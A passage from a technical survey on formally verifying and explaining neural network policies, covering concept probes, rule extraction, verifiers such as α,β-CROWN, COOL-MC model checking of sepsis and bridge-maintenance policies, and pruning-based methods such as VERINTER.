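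An intervention can also make it seem that the network uses a term when it doesn't. If fuel is always low at the fixed point in the recorded runs, the fitting procedure may give "low fuel" the vector (−1, 1), which involves both neurons. Adding this vector raises h₂, and the taxi turns towards the station as if it had responded to fuel. To tell whether it responds to fuel or to the fixed point, the experimenter needs states where the two don't coincide, such as a nearly empty tank far from the fixed point, and has to change h₁ alone. Even if this change has no effect, the network may still use fuel, because another layer may hold a second copy of the information.

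*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which describes a tool for extracting rules from activations, also treats intervention as a separate step needed before probing can support a causal claim. Whether an engineer needs that step depends on what the probe is for. A probe that detects obstacles reliably can supply the truth value of "obstacle ahead" even if the policy ignores the information. In that case, however, the probe cannot explain why the policy brakes, and anyone who traces the verdict back through it will arrive at the wrong neurons.

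### Specifications written with named concepts

Fitting a probe requires labels for each concept, and with camera images people usually have to supply them. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took the concepts from CLIP instead, a model that learned from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Their specification language has two kinds of basic statement. One compares the strength of two concepts in an image, as in "wheels > ears", and the other gives the network's answer, as in "predict(truck)". With "not", "and" and "or", a developer can build specifications such as

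predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears,

which requires that whenever the network answers "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears.

To ground the concepts, Mangal and colleagues wrote several captions for each one, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged their CLIP vectors to get a concept vector *q*. They also fitted a map z = Mw + d from the network's own representation *w* of an image to CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept is then the cosine similarity of *z* and *q*, (z · q)/(‖z‖‖q‖).

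The method was tested on an image classifier with 96.73% test accuracy on ten classes. The dataset, RIVAL10, has 18 annotated attributes, and an attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing relevant attributes with irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. On test images of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except for those involving the attribute "text". The fitted map accounted for about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors.

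Some of the remaining error affects what the concepts mean. In one case the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the image itself, but its classification method gave "ship" when applied to the classifier's representation as translated by the fitted map. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two representations do not match fully, but it could also mean that the map worked correctly, because it recovered what the classifier had represented. The case shows that "wheels are present" can refer to the image or to the network's representation of it, and a safety specification is normally about the image.

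The proof itself is fairly simple, because it involves only the classifier's final layer, which is linear. The length ‖z‖ appears on both sides of a comparison and cancels, so "wheels > ears" becomes

z · q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖ > z · q_ears/‖q_ears‖,

which is a linear condition on *w*. A solver then searches a region for a representation that the classifier calls a truck but for which the condition fails. If there is none, the specification holds throughout the region. Each search took at most a few seconds.

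Choosing the region was harder. For each class, Mangal and colleagues built a box from the lowest and highest value of every coordinate over the images in the class. Such a box also contains combinations of values that no image produces, and many of the violations appeared to come from these combinations. Restricting the box to correctly classified images made the violations smaller, and splitting it into smaller boxes, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars, reduced them further. Three of the smaller boxes satisfied every specification, but each contained only a single point. The researchers conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning the concepts have in CLIP.

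The experiments tested an image classifier, not a policy. The same test could be applied to a driving policy by replacing the class "truck" with the action "brake", but the result would still concern one image at a time. Checking a PCTL formula about whole runs would also require a model of how the road scene changes over time.

### Rules over neuron values

Feature-guided analysis, which Divya Gopinath and others introduced in 2023, needs labelled images but gives more explicit rules. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the work on new networks and wrote their own implementation, because the original code was not public. They record the activations of a layer near the output and fit a decision tree that predicts from them whether a feature is present in the image. Each branch of the tree compares one neuron with a threshold. If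 all the training images that reach a leaf have the feature, the path to that leaf becomes a rule, for example

N₁,₃₁ ≤ 4.32 ∧ N₁,₄₅ ≤ 1.94 ⟹ feature present,

where N₁,₃₁ is neuron 31 of layer 1. For each feature, the researchers keep the rule that covers the most training images and measure it on test images.

The original study used TaxiNet, a network that tracks the centre line of a runway (and has nothing to do with the taxi on its grid), and YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for driving. The replication used networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of lymphoma, a type of cancer. The averages over all features were:

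| Network | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 76.65% | 61.88% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.25% | 32.13% | 18.1 |
| Digits | 99.63% | 60.30% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 99.37% | 46.08% | 14.0 |

The near-perfect precision in the last two rows is partly due to the choice of features. Those features are the classes that the network was trained to separate, or combinations of them, whereas TaxiNet's features include shadows and skid marks. TaxiNet also had only 450 images. Its rule for "no skid marks" was based on five training images and had a precision of 0 on the test set. Formica and colleagues consider the longer rules compact enough for engineers to read, but this is doubtful for the rule for digits containing a circle, which has 52 conditions.

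Recall also depends on the network. Average recall was 60%, 76% and 82% for three networks that classify digits. For versions of one lymphoma classifier trained on different data, recall ranged from 67% to 90%, while precision stayed above 97%. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to ground its concepts again.

*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins rules for the same feature with "or" so that together they can cover more cases. In its example of 7,203 images, 4,000 have the feature. One rule selects 2,900 of these and 31 images that lack the feature, so its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%. A second rule selects the other 1,100 and 221 images that lack the feature. Because the two rules come from different leaves of one tree, no image satisfies both, and their recalls add up to 100%. The combined precision falls to about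 94%. In the experiments, combining the ten best rules raised test recall by about 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, and lowered precision by less than one point.

### What a proof leaves out when a probe misses

Recall matters as soon as a probe or rule stands in for the real proposition in a proof. Suppose a car must brake whenever there is an obstacle ahead, and a verifier proves that the policy brakes whenever a probe reports an obstacle. If the probe misses 1% of obstacles, the proof does not cover them. On a drive with 20 obstacles, if the misses are independent, the probability of meeting at least one that the proof does not cover is

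1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

The proof therefore cannot support a 1% bound on the probability of ever failing to brake, even though the verifier made no error. The best rule for pedestrians in YOLOv4-Tiny has a test recall of 35%, so a similar proof using that rule would leave out nearly two thirds of the images that show a pedestrian.

The obstacles that the probe misses may also be the most dangerous ones, because the probe and the policy depend on the same activations. If an obstacle barely changes those activations, the probe may miss it and the policy may not brake for it. Suppose the policy fails to brake for 0.5% of obstacles, and all of these are among the 1% that the probe misses. The proof is still valid, because it covers only the obstacles that the probe detects, but the policy fails to brake for half of the rest.

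Test scores can hide such a gap. If 100 of 10,000 test images contain an obstacle, a probe that misses one of them and raises no false alarms is 99.99% accurate. Even a perfect score on those 100 obstacles is weak evidence, because a probe that misses 3% of obstacles has nearly a 5% chance of achieving it. It takes about 300 obstacles without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, and the result holds only for obstacles like those in the test.

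An engineer can lower the probe's threshold so that it reports obstacles more readily. The extra false alarms make the property stricter, because the policy must then brake in more situations. For a proposition that permits an action, such as "the road is clear", false positives are the errors to avoid, because they permit the action when it may be unsafe.

### Learning the formula from labelled states

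Sometimes the terms already have a clear meaning but the formula is missing. For example, an expert may recognise dangerous situations without being able to state a general rule. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (Rens, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents Learn-pCTL, an algorithm for this case. It takes a probability threshold, a step limit, a set of states that an expert has labelled safe or dangerous, and an MDP whose states consist of relations between objects. It returns formulas that hold in every safe state and in no dangerous one.

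The search begins with very general formulas and makes them more specific one step at a time. A step can add a relation, require two variables to refer to the same object, replace a variable with a particular object, or change "eventually" to "always". A model checker computes the states in which each candidate holds. If a candidate fails in any safe state, the algorithm drops it and all its more specific versions, since they would fail there too.

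Rens and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated warehouse with containers of water, containers of rubidium (which reacts explosively with water) and separators. The hidden formula was

P≥0.9 (F≤3 rubidium on a separator on water).

With four or eight safe examples and up to eight dangerous ones, Learn-pCTL recovered this formula every time, after trying about 250 to 390 candidates on average. It did much worse when the hidden formula contained an "or", which its language cannot express. In that case, it found no formula when given eight safe examples and four or more dangerous ones.

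In these experiments, a formula counted as true in a state if some policy, rather than a fixed one, could make it true. For a known policy, Rens and colleagues propose running the same search on the Markov chain it induces, provided the policy is deterministic and memoryless. They report no experiments with this method. In their imagined example, a warehouse robot avoids crashes for ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.5 before an expert changes its policy and at least 0.7 afterwards. The user has to supply the probability threshold and the step limit, so finding the figure of 0.7 would take several runs with different thresholds.

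Learn-pCTL works only with relations that someone has already grounded, such as "on" and "contains water", and it treats every label as correct. If a probe supplied the labels and marked one dangerous state as safe, the algorithm would reject the correct formula, which is false in that state, and return either a formula that accepts the dangerous state or no formula.

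## Checking whether the policy satisfies the formula

Two kinds of program can check whether a trained policy satisfies a formula. A neural network verifier analyzes the network's weights and tries to prove that the policy takes the required action for every input in a continuous region, such as the region in the ACAS Xu property about a nearby intruder. A model checker analyzes the Markov chain that the policy induces and computes the probability of an event over a whole run. The verifier is the right choice when the formula concerns a single decision and there are too many inputs to enumerate. A PCTL formula about whole runs requires the model checker, which needs a finite model of the environment.

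### Bounds and cases

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the layers. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper bounds gives y ≤ 2, which does not prove the requirement. No input produces 2, because h₁ equals 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ equals 1 only at (0, 1). Interval arithmetic loses this connection between h₁ and h₂ because it keeps only a separate range for each neuron.

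Splitting on the state of h₁ recovers it:

- If h₁ is on, x₁ is larger than x₂. Then h₂ is off, and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If h₁ is off, x₁ is at most x₂. Then y = h₂ = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover all inputs, so *y* never exceeds 1, and the input (1, 0) reaches that value. The proof depends on the states of the neurons, because fixing them makes the network linear in each case.

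Verifiers automate this with a method called "branch and bound". They compute a bound on the output and, if it is too loose, pick a neuron that could be either on or off and split the problem into those two cases. A case needs no further splitting once its bound proves the requirement, so a verifier may finish long before it has tried every combination of on and off neurons. To check a policy, an engineer subtracts the output for each of the other actions from the output for the required action, then uses the verifier to try to prove that all the differences are positive throughout the region.

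It is tempting to read such a proof as an explanation, with h₁ as the neuron responsible for the bound. But the same bound has proofs that never mention the state of h₁. One of them cuts the square of inputs into quarters and applies interval arithmetic to each. If both inputs are at most 0.5, neither neuron exceeds 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. If x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.5, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1. The other two quarters are mirror images of these. Another proof uses straight lines instead of ranges. For *z* between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

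y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

with no splitting at all. Which neurons a proof splits on therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a list of them is not a list of the neurons that matter for safety.

### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and used it to check the ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs to that neuron keep failing. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each, and some of the proofs took hours.

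These networks are now a routine test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The verifier α,β-CROWN placed first among seven ranked tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and first among thirteen in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The developers of the second-place verifier in 2026 built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

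α,β-CROWN bounds neurons with straight lines, as in the last proof above, and does the calculation on graphics processors. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines. If the input *z* of a ReLU can have either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below relu(z). Suppose the verifier has to find a lower bound for *y* in the small network. With slope 1 for h₁ and slope 0 for h₂, the bound is x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. The verifier searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. The β refers to a way of including the conditions of a case, such as "h₁ is on", in the same calculation. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a solver for mixed integer programs, which represents the state of each neuron by a variable that is either 0 or 1.

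The 2026 competition had 3,618 test instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Four of its benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| ViT | Image classification by transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

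The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input region also matters. Some properties for the network with 138 million parameters let only one pixel change. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, and their properties let each pixel value change by at most 1/255. A benchmark may also include instances that no tool can settle in time. Verifiers do not yet scale to whole language models, so Ladner and Althoff had to verify replacement networks one layer at a time. At each layer, they built the set of possible activations from the activations that reworded sentences produced, rather than deriving it from the model's input.

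The LinearizeNN benchmark partly solves the problem that bounds on pixels mean little for camera images. It puts a second network in front of the aircraft's controller to generate the controller's input image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover a range of positions and headings. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it does not cover a fallen branch on the taxiway if the generator never produces one.

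An engineer should also check whether a tool's report that a property holds is a proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, so they are not proofs. NNV, another entrant, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring discourages mistakes by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

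Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running it rounds. In 2026, the organisers ran every reported counterexample through the network again and required its input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. In a policy, rounding could change the action whenever the two largest outputs are nearly equal. Proving that the required action's output exceeds the others by a small margin gives some protection.

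### Describing the unsafe inputs

If the requirement for the small network had been y ≤ 0.8, the network would have failed it, and a verifier would typically have returned one counterexample, such as (1, 0). An engineer also needs to know how far the problem extends, which the two cases show completely. With h₁ on, the network violates the requirement when x₁ − x₂ > 0.8, and with h₁ off, when x₂ − x₁ > 0.8. The unsafe inputs are therefore exactly those whose coordinates differ by more than 0.8, which form two triangles covering 4% of the square.

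Two of the competing tools can produce such descriptions. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples, while CORA encloses the unsafe inputs in a simpler shape and repeatedly refines it. An enclosure may contain some safe inputs, but every input outside it is safe, so it suits a guard, a separate program that hands control to a backup whenever the input falls inside the enclosure.

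An exact description can become very long, because in the worst case it has a separate piece for every pattern of active neurons. It is also only as readable as the inputs. An engineer could use "the intruder is between 300 and 350 feet away", but not a list of inequalities between pixels. We also can't determine from the unsafe region alone how often the machine will enter it, because that depends on the environment.

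### Building the chain the policy induces

COOL-MC, the tool that checked the taxi's policy, takes the environment into account and never examines the weights. Gross gives the procedure, which starts from the initial state:

1. Take a state that is not yet in the chain. If it has no further bearing on the formula, do not expand it.
2. Compute which atomic propositions hold in the state and attach them as labels.
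3. Give the network the observation for this state and read off the action it selects.
4. Find the transitions of that action in the MDP and add them to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
5. Repeat these steps for every state that the transitions lead to, until no new states appear.
6. Pass the finished chain and the formula to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which returns the probability and the verdict.

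Only step 3 involves the network, so the network's depth and width affect how long each query takes but not whether the method works. The method requires a memoryless policy and discrete states and actions. If the policy must depend on past information, the engineer can add that information to the state, but this makes the model larger.

For a stochastic policy, Gross and Spieker expand every action with a probability above zero and build the weighted chain described earlier. In three small games, they compared this method with a shortcut that follows only the most likely action. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall under falling objects, and in Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles.

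| Game and event | States, likeliest action | States, all actions | Time, likeliest action | Time, all actions | Probability, likeliest action | Probability, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 123 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s | 0 | 1 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s | 0.84 | 0.84 |

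The shortcut gave the right answer in two of the games but not in Crazy Climber, the wall-climbing game from the first section. In each game, the stochastic policy could reach as many states as the full MDP contained. This is expected when a network gives every action at least a tiny probability, and it removes the main advantage of building the chain step by step. Storm itself took a negligible part of the time. For Crazy Climber, building and checking the full MDP without a policy took 0.4 seconds, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds must have gone into querying the network and assembling the chain.

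The number of states usually limits what can be checked. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible states, and a continuous feature makes it infinite. Gross and Spieker describe work by Bacci and Parker, who handle continuous states by constructing a finite model guaranteed to cover the behaviour of the real one. They use mixed integer programs to bound what the network can do in each part of the state space. This combines the two kinds of verdict, since it covers both continuous inputs and sequences of decisions, but Gross and Spieker point out that such methods scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons.

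### Two complete analyses

In two studies published in 2026, Gross starts with a model, verifies a policy on it, and then explains the policy. One is the sepsis study mentioned earlier. The other, *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-Bridge Network Maintenance*, concerns a policy that decides each year how to maintain three bridges. Both policies are neural networks with four layers of 512 neurons each.

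| | Sepsis | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| States in the MDP | 717 | 156,579 |
| Transitions in the MDP | 112,821 | 50,915,203 |
| States in the induced chain | 717 | 27,856 |
| Transitions in the induced chain | 35,045 | 227,468 |
| Event | Patient survives | A bridge fails within 20 years |
| Probability under the policy | 87.51% | 3.55% |
| Best any policy can do | 87.51% | 0% |

The sepsis policy can reach every state in its model, so fixing the policy removes transitions but no states. For the bridges, fixing the policy reduces the number of transitions by a factor of more than 200.

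### Sepsis treatment

The sepsis model comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients. Its designers grouped the patients' conditions into clusters, each of which became a state with 47 average clinical values. Gross added an initial state that sends patients to these clusters in the proportions seen at admission. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each state appears in the model only as an identification number, because including all 47 values would have produced files of several gigabytes and exhausted the memory.

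Gross first established what any policy could achieve. The probability of survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.51% under the best. No policy can reduce the probability of severe organ dysfunction, defined as a score in the top quarter, below 44.28%. With these limits, we can judge how close a trained policy comes to the best possible result.

The trained policy reached the upper limit. Gross first computed an optimal policy with the model checker and trained the network to copy its actions. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a shield (a program that overrides unwanted actions) replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The network therefore learned the solution it was given, and the result is not evidence that reinforcement learning would have found that solution unaided.

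Further queries show how the policy treats patients. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors. At some point, 54.1% receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors, and 10.3% receive the maximum of both. A clinician could ask about any other combination by labelling the states and writing the corresponding formula.

To find out which inputs the policy depends on, Gross deleted all the connections leaving one input neuron at a time, rebuilt the chain and recomputed the survival probability. Removing the total fluid dose of the previous four hours lowered the probability most. Gross also left the network intact, shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the states, and recorded how much the selected actions changed. The previous dose ranked first in 93.4% of states. Gross also reports that every patient eventually reaches a state where it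 ranks first, but this adds little because the share of such states is so high.

Gross suspects that the policy continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which would be a serious weakness wherever dose and condition are not related as they are in the model. But the network could also be using the dose to identify the state and then recalling the action it learned to copy. This would be possible if the average dose differs between most of the states, because each state has one fixed set of average values. Either explanation would put the previous dose at the top of the ranking. Changing the dose while holding the other 46 values fixed could help distinguish them, because the action should change steadily if the policy continues the last dose but jump irregularly if it looks up the state.

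The deletion test may overstate how much the policy needs the dose, because removing all the connections from an input has the same effect as setting that input to zero. If the network receives doses in their original units, a zero means that the patient has had no fluid. Part of the drop in survival could therefore come from giving the policy false information rather than from withholding the dose. Retraining the policy without this input would be a fairer test.

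### Bridge maintenance

The bridge model has three bridges, each with a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), the scale American inspectors use. Each bridge starts at 7, 8 or 9. Every year the policy chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, at costs of 0, 1, 2 and 4. A budget of 10 covers four years and then resets. The reward for each year without a failure is 1 minus a share of the cost, so the policy gets more reward by spending less, as long as no bridge fails.

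A failure probability of 3.55% satisfies P≤0.05 (F failed) but violates P≤0.01 (F failed). Gross also found an 11.9% probability that some bridge becomes critical and a 36.2% probability that some bridge becomes poor. The chain for the last query has 5,174 states, compared with 27,856 for failure, because COOL-MC can stop expanding a run as soon as one bridge is poor. The policy almost never exhausts its budget (the probability is about one in a million), and another policy could avoid failure altogether, so this policy could evidently have spent its budget better.

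Gross then measured how sensitive the network's output is to each input, by computing the gradient in every reachable state and averaging its absolute value. The year and the position in the budget cycle had the highest averages, 2.53 and 2.41. The averages for the conditions of bridges 1, 2 and 3 were 2.09, 1.28 and 0.88. Ideally, the policy would respond most to whichever bridge is in the worst condition. When only bridge 1 was in bad condition, its condition ranked first. But when only bridge 2 was in bad condition, the output was still more sensitive to the condition of bridge 1 (1.43) than to that of bridge 2 (1.11), and when only bridge 3 was in bad condition, its condition ranked sixth. Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3.

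The policy's actions make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. Its most common choice, in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3. The low gradient may reflect this routine major maintenance, since a bridge that often receives it has less need for maintenance decisions that depend on its condition. Directly querying the probability that each bridge fails would show whether bridge 3 is at greater risk.

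A feature with a high gradient is not necessarily important for safety either. The policy's output is sensitive to small changes in the condition of bridge 1, but the failure probability barely depends on the policy knowing that condition precisely. When Gross reduced the policy's information about it to three levels, replacing conditions 0–3 with 2, conditions 4–6 with 5, and conditions 7–9 with 7, the failure probability changed only from 3.547% to 3.542%.

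Changing the year had a much larger effect. When Gross altered this input so that the policy always saw one of the final four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Using years from any other budget cycle left the probability unchanged. The policy has apparently learned to save on maintenance near the end, when a neglected bridge is unlikely to fail before the episode stops. Neither the reward nor the original formula accounts for the bridges' final condition, so a bridge that reaches year 20 in critical condition counts as a success. Adding a requirement about the bridges' condition in the final year would fix this omission in the formula.

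### A verdict on an estimated model

Storm's answer depends on the probabilities in the model, which may be wrong. For the bridge model, Gross took the probabilities for four of the ten conditions from an earlier study of bridge cables and constructed the rest, so 3.55% is not an estimate for any real bridge. The policy's behaviour near the end of the planning period is a more useful finding, because it concerns how the policy responds to an input and could also hold in a better model.

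The sepsis model uses real data, but little of it relative to the model's size. It has nearly 18,000 state-action pairs, about one per patient, although each patient contributes several steps. Some treatments must be rare in some conditions. Gross adds that clustering discards clinical detail and that practice may have changed since the records were collected, between 2001 and 2012. The model's designers intended it for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide treatment.

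The worked example from the first section shows how much an estimate can matter. Action *b* satisfied the 1% bound there, with an accident probability of 0.004 on each step. Suppose that this figure came from two accidents in 500 trials. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.44%. If we keep the probability of staying in *s* at 0.496, the total risk then lies between

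0.0005/0.504 ≈ 0.1% and 0.0144/0.504 ≈ 2.9%.

The formula could easily be false, even though the model checker's calculation was correct. At the same accident rate, the whole interval would meet the bound only after roughly 18,000 trials. Without that much data, an engineer can give the model checker a range for each uncertain probability and have it compute the worst case. The resulting verdict is weaker, but it accounts for the uncertainty.

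### Explanations of inputs and the layers behind them

In both studies, the explanations relate the verdict to the policy's inputs. They can show that a policy depends on the previous dose or the year, and recomputing the probability shows whether that dependence matters for the formula. Unlike a ranking of weights by size, the explanations depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling or reordering the hidden neurons does not affect them.

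For the same reason, these methods cannot locate anything inside the network. Within a region where no neuron switches on or off, the gradient of a network with *k* layers is the product

Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ … D₁ W₁,

where each Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every neuron of layer *i* that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off. A single entry of this product adds up the contributions of all the paths from one input to one output. The score of 2.09 for bridge 1 could come from a few strong paths, or from thousands that largely cancel. Even the deletion of connections in the sepsis study, which does change weights, amounts to setting an input to zero and leaves the roles of the 2,048 hidden neurons unknown.

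Whether this matters depends on the repair. Gross suggests retraining the bridge policy with an architecture that treats the bridges alike, which does not require understanding the old neurons. (The study describes the bridges as heterogeneous, so some difference in treatment may be justified.) Replacing the network with a decision tree distilled from it would not require this either. But an engineer who wants to keep the network and correct only its behaviour in the last four years has to trace the verdict further, to the connections that carry the information about the year, as VERINTER, Gross and Spieker's pruning method, attempts to do.

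## Tracing the verdict to connections and neurons

VERINTER (for "verify and interpret"), the pruning method of Gross and Spieker, deletes part of a policy's network and measures how the probability in the formula changes. It takes an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL formula, and works as follows:

1. Build the Markov chain that the policy induces, and have Storm compute the probability *m* of the event in the formula.
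2. Set a chosen group of weights to zero.
3. Build a new chain for the pruned policy, starting again from the initial state, because the pruned policy may take other actions and reach other states.
4. Compute the probability m̂ of the same event in the new chain.
5. Compare m̂ with *m*. If the pruned policy violates the formula, treat the group as essential for safety. If it doesn't, prune more.

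Gross and Spieker use three methods to choose which connections to remove. Pruning by size removes a fixed share of one layer's weights, smallest first. Random pruning removes the same share without regard to size. Feature pruning removes every connection that leaves one input neuron, so the network no longer receives that feature.

They trained policies for five environments by deep Q-learning and report one pruned feature for each:

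| Environment | Safety measure | Pruned feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Finishes two jobs | Passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | px_0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | "no_fall" | px_1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | No collision within 100 steps | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

Only the Avoidance policy became much less safe. The Freeway result fell by one percentage point, no more than the gap between the 0.99 in the table and the 100% in the paper's text for the same policy.

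The Crazy Climber row is probably mislabelled. The last two columns are supposed to give the probability that the policy meets the safety measure, so a 0 for "no_fall" would mean the climber always falls. But according to the text, this policy avoids falls. If 0 is the probability of falling, the row is another case where pruning changed nothing. If the label is right, removing a feature could not have made the policy less safe, because the climber already fell every time.

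The taxi can do without its passenger's x-coordinate. After the first job, passengers appear at only four locations, and if these all have different y-coordinates, the y-coordinate alone is enough to tell them apart. An unchanged probability therefore means that the policy can do without a feature while it still has all the others. Finding features that can replace each other requires removing them together. The taxi's ten features have 1,024 subsets, few enough to check them all.

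### Pruning by size and by layer

In the first layer of the taxi's network, pruning by size removed more connections than random pruning before the measured probabilities changed. Gross and Spieker also pruned each layer separately and measured the probability that the taxi finishes two jobs and the probability that it picks up a passenger and then visits the gas station. No single layer had a dominant effect, and pruning the early layers was not consistently more harmful than pruning the later ones.

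In one case, pruning about 42% of the first layer slightly raised the probability of finishing two jobs. The unpruned policy already finished both with probability 1, so lighter pruning had presumably lowered the probability first. Removing more weights can evidently reverse part of that drop.

This complicates the rule that a violation identifies essential connections. Suppose the formula holds with 40% of a layer's weights removed and fails with 45% removed. In a layer with ten inputs and 32 neurons, the two networks differ by only 16 weights. Those 16 became essential only after 128 others had been removed. Removing the same 16 from the intact network might not violate the formula, so an engineer has to run that test too and compare the result with that of removing random groups of 16.

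### Restoring weights after pruning

PruVer, by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, also combines pruning with verification. According to Gross and Spieker, it concentrates on reachability, meaning whether the pruned policy can get to certain states, while VERINTER computes exact probabilities for more complex PCTL formulas. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, describe a related procedure that relies on testing instead of proof:

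1. Prune as many weights as possible while the average reward over 100 runs stays above a set level.
2. Search for runs that violate the specification, using Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new test in light of the earlier results.
3. In each failed run, work backwards to the recovery state, the last state from which the original network could still have finished the run safely.
4. Compare the two networks' actions in the recovery states, and compute how strongly each weight of the pruned network affects the difference.
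5. In each layer, restore the weights with the strongest effect, and keep adding more until every failed run comes out right.

In Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the researchers removed 95% of the weights. The pruned network still earned enough reward, but the search found 37 runs that broke the limits on the cart's position, its momentum or the pole's angle. The researchers then restored weights until these runs were safe, which still left 94.6% of the weights removed. In the two harder tasks, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, the final networks had 39.48% and 42.35% of their weights removed.

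For tracing a verdict, the restored 0.4% in Cartpole is more interesting than the compression, because this small group of weights corrects a known set of failures. But this group, too, was needed only in a network that had lost nearly all its other weights. The correction also covers only the failures that the search found, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues left formal verification to future work.

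Policies often tolerate heavy pruning. Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, reduced the size of policy networks by up to 400 times, though part of this came from storing each weight with fewer bits. If a formula still holds after a few connections are removed, we would therefore expect the same result from removing almost any other few.

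Engineers may also be able to show that pruning a group of weights leaves the verdict unchanged without building a new chain. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) derives a limit on how far certain kinds of pruning can shift a controller's output. Suppose a policy takes the action with the largest output. If pruning shifts no output by more than ε, and the chosen action leads by more than 2ε in every reachable state, then every action stays the same, and so does the verdict. If the lead is smaller in any of these states, the engineer has to build the new chain.

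### The value that replaces a feature

The neurons of the first layer receive

z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d + b,

where f₁ to f_d are the features, each wᵢ is the list of weights leaving feature *i*, and *b* is the list of biases. Setting wᵢ to zero has the same effect as setting fᵢ to zero, so pruning a feature can give the network false information, as it may have done with the dose in the sepsis study.

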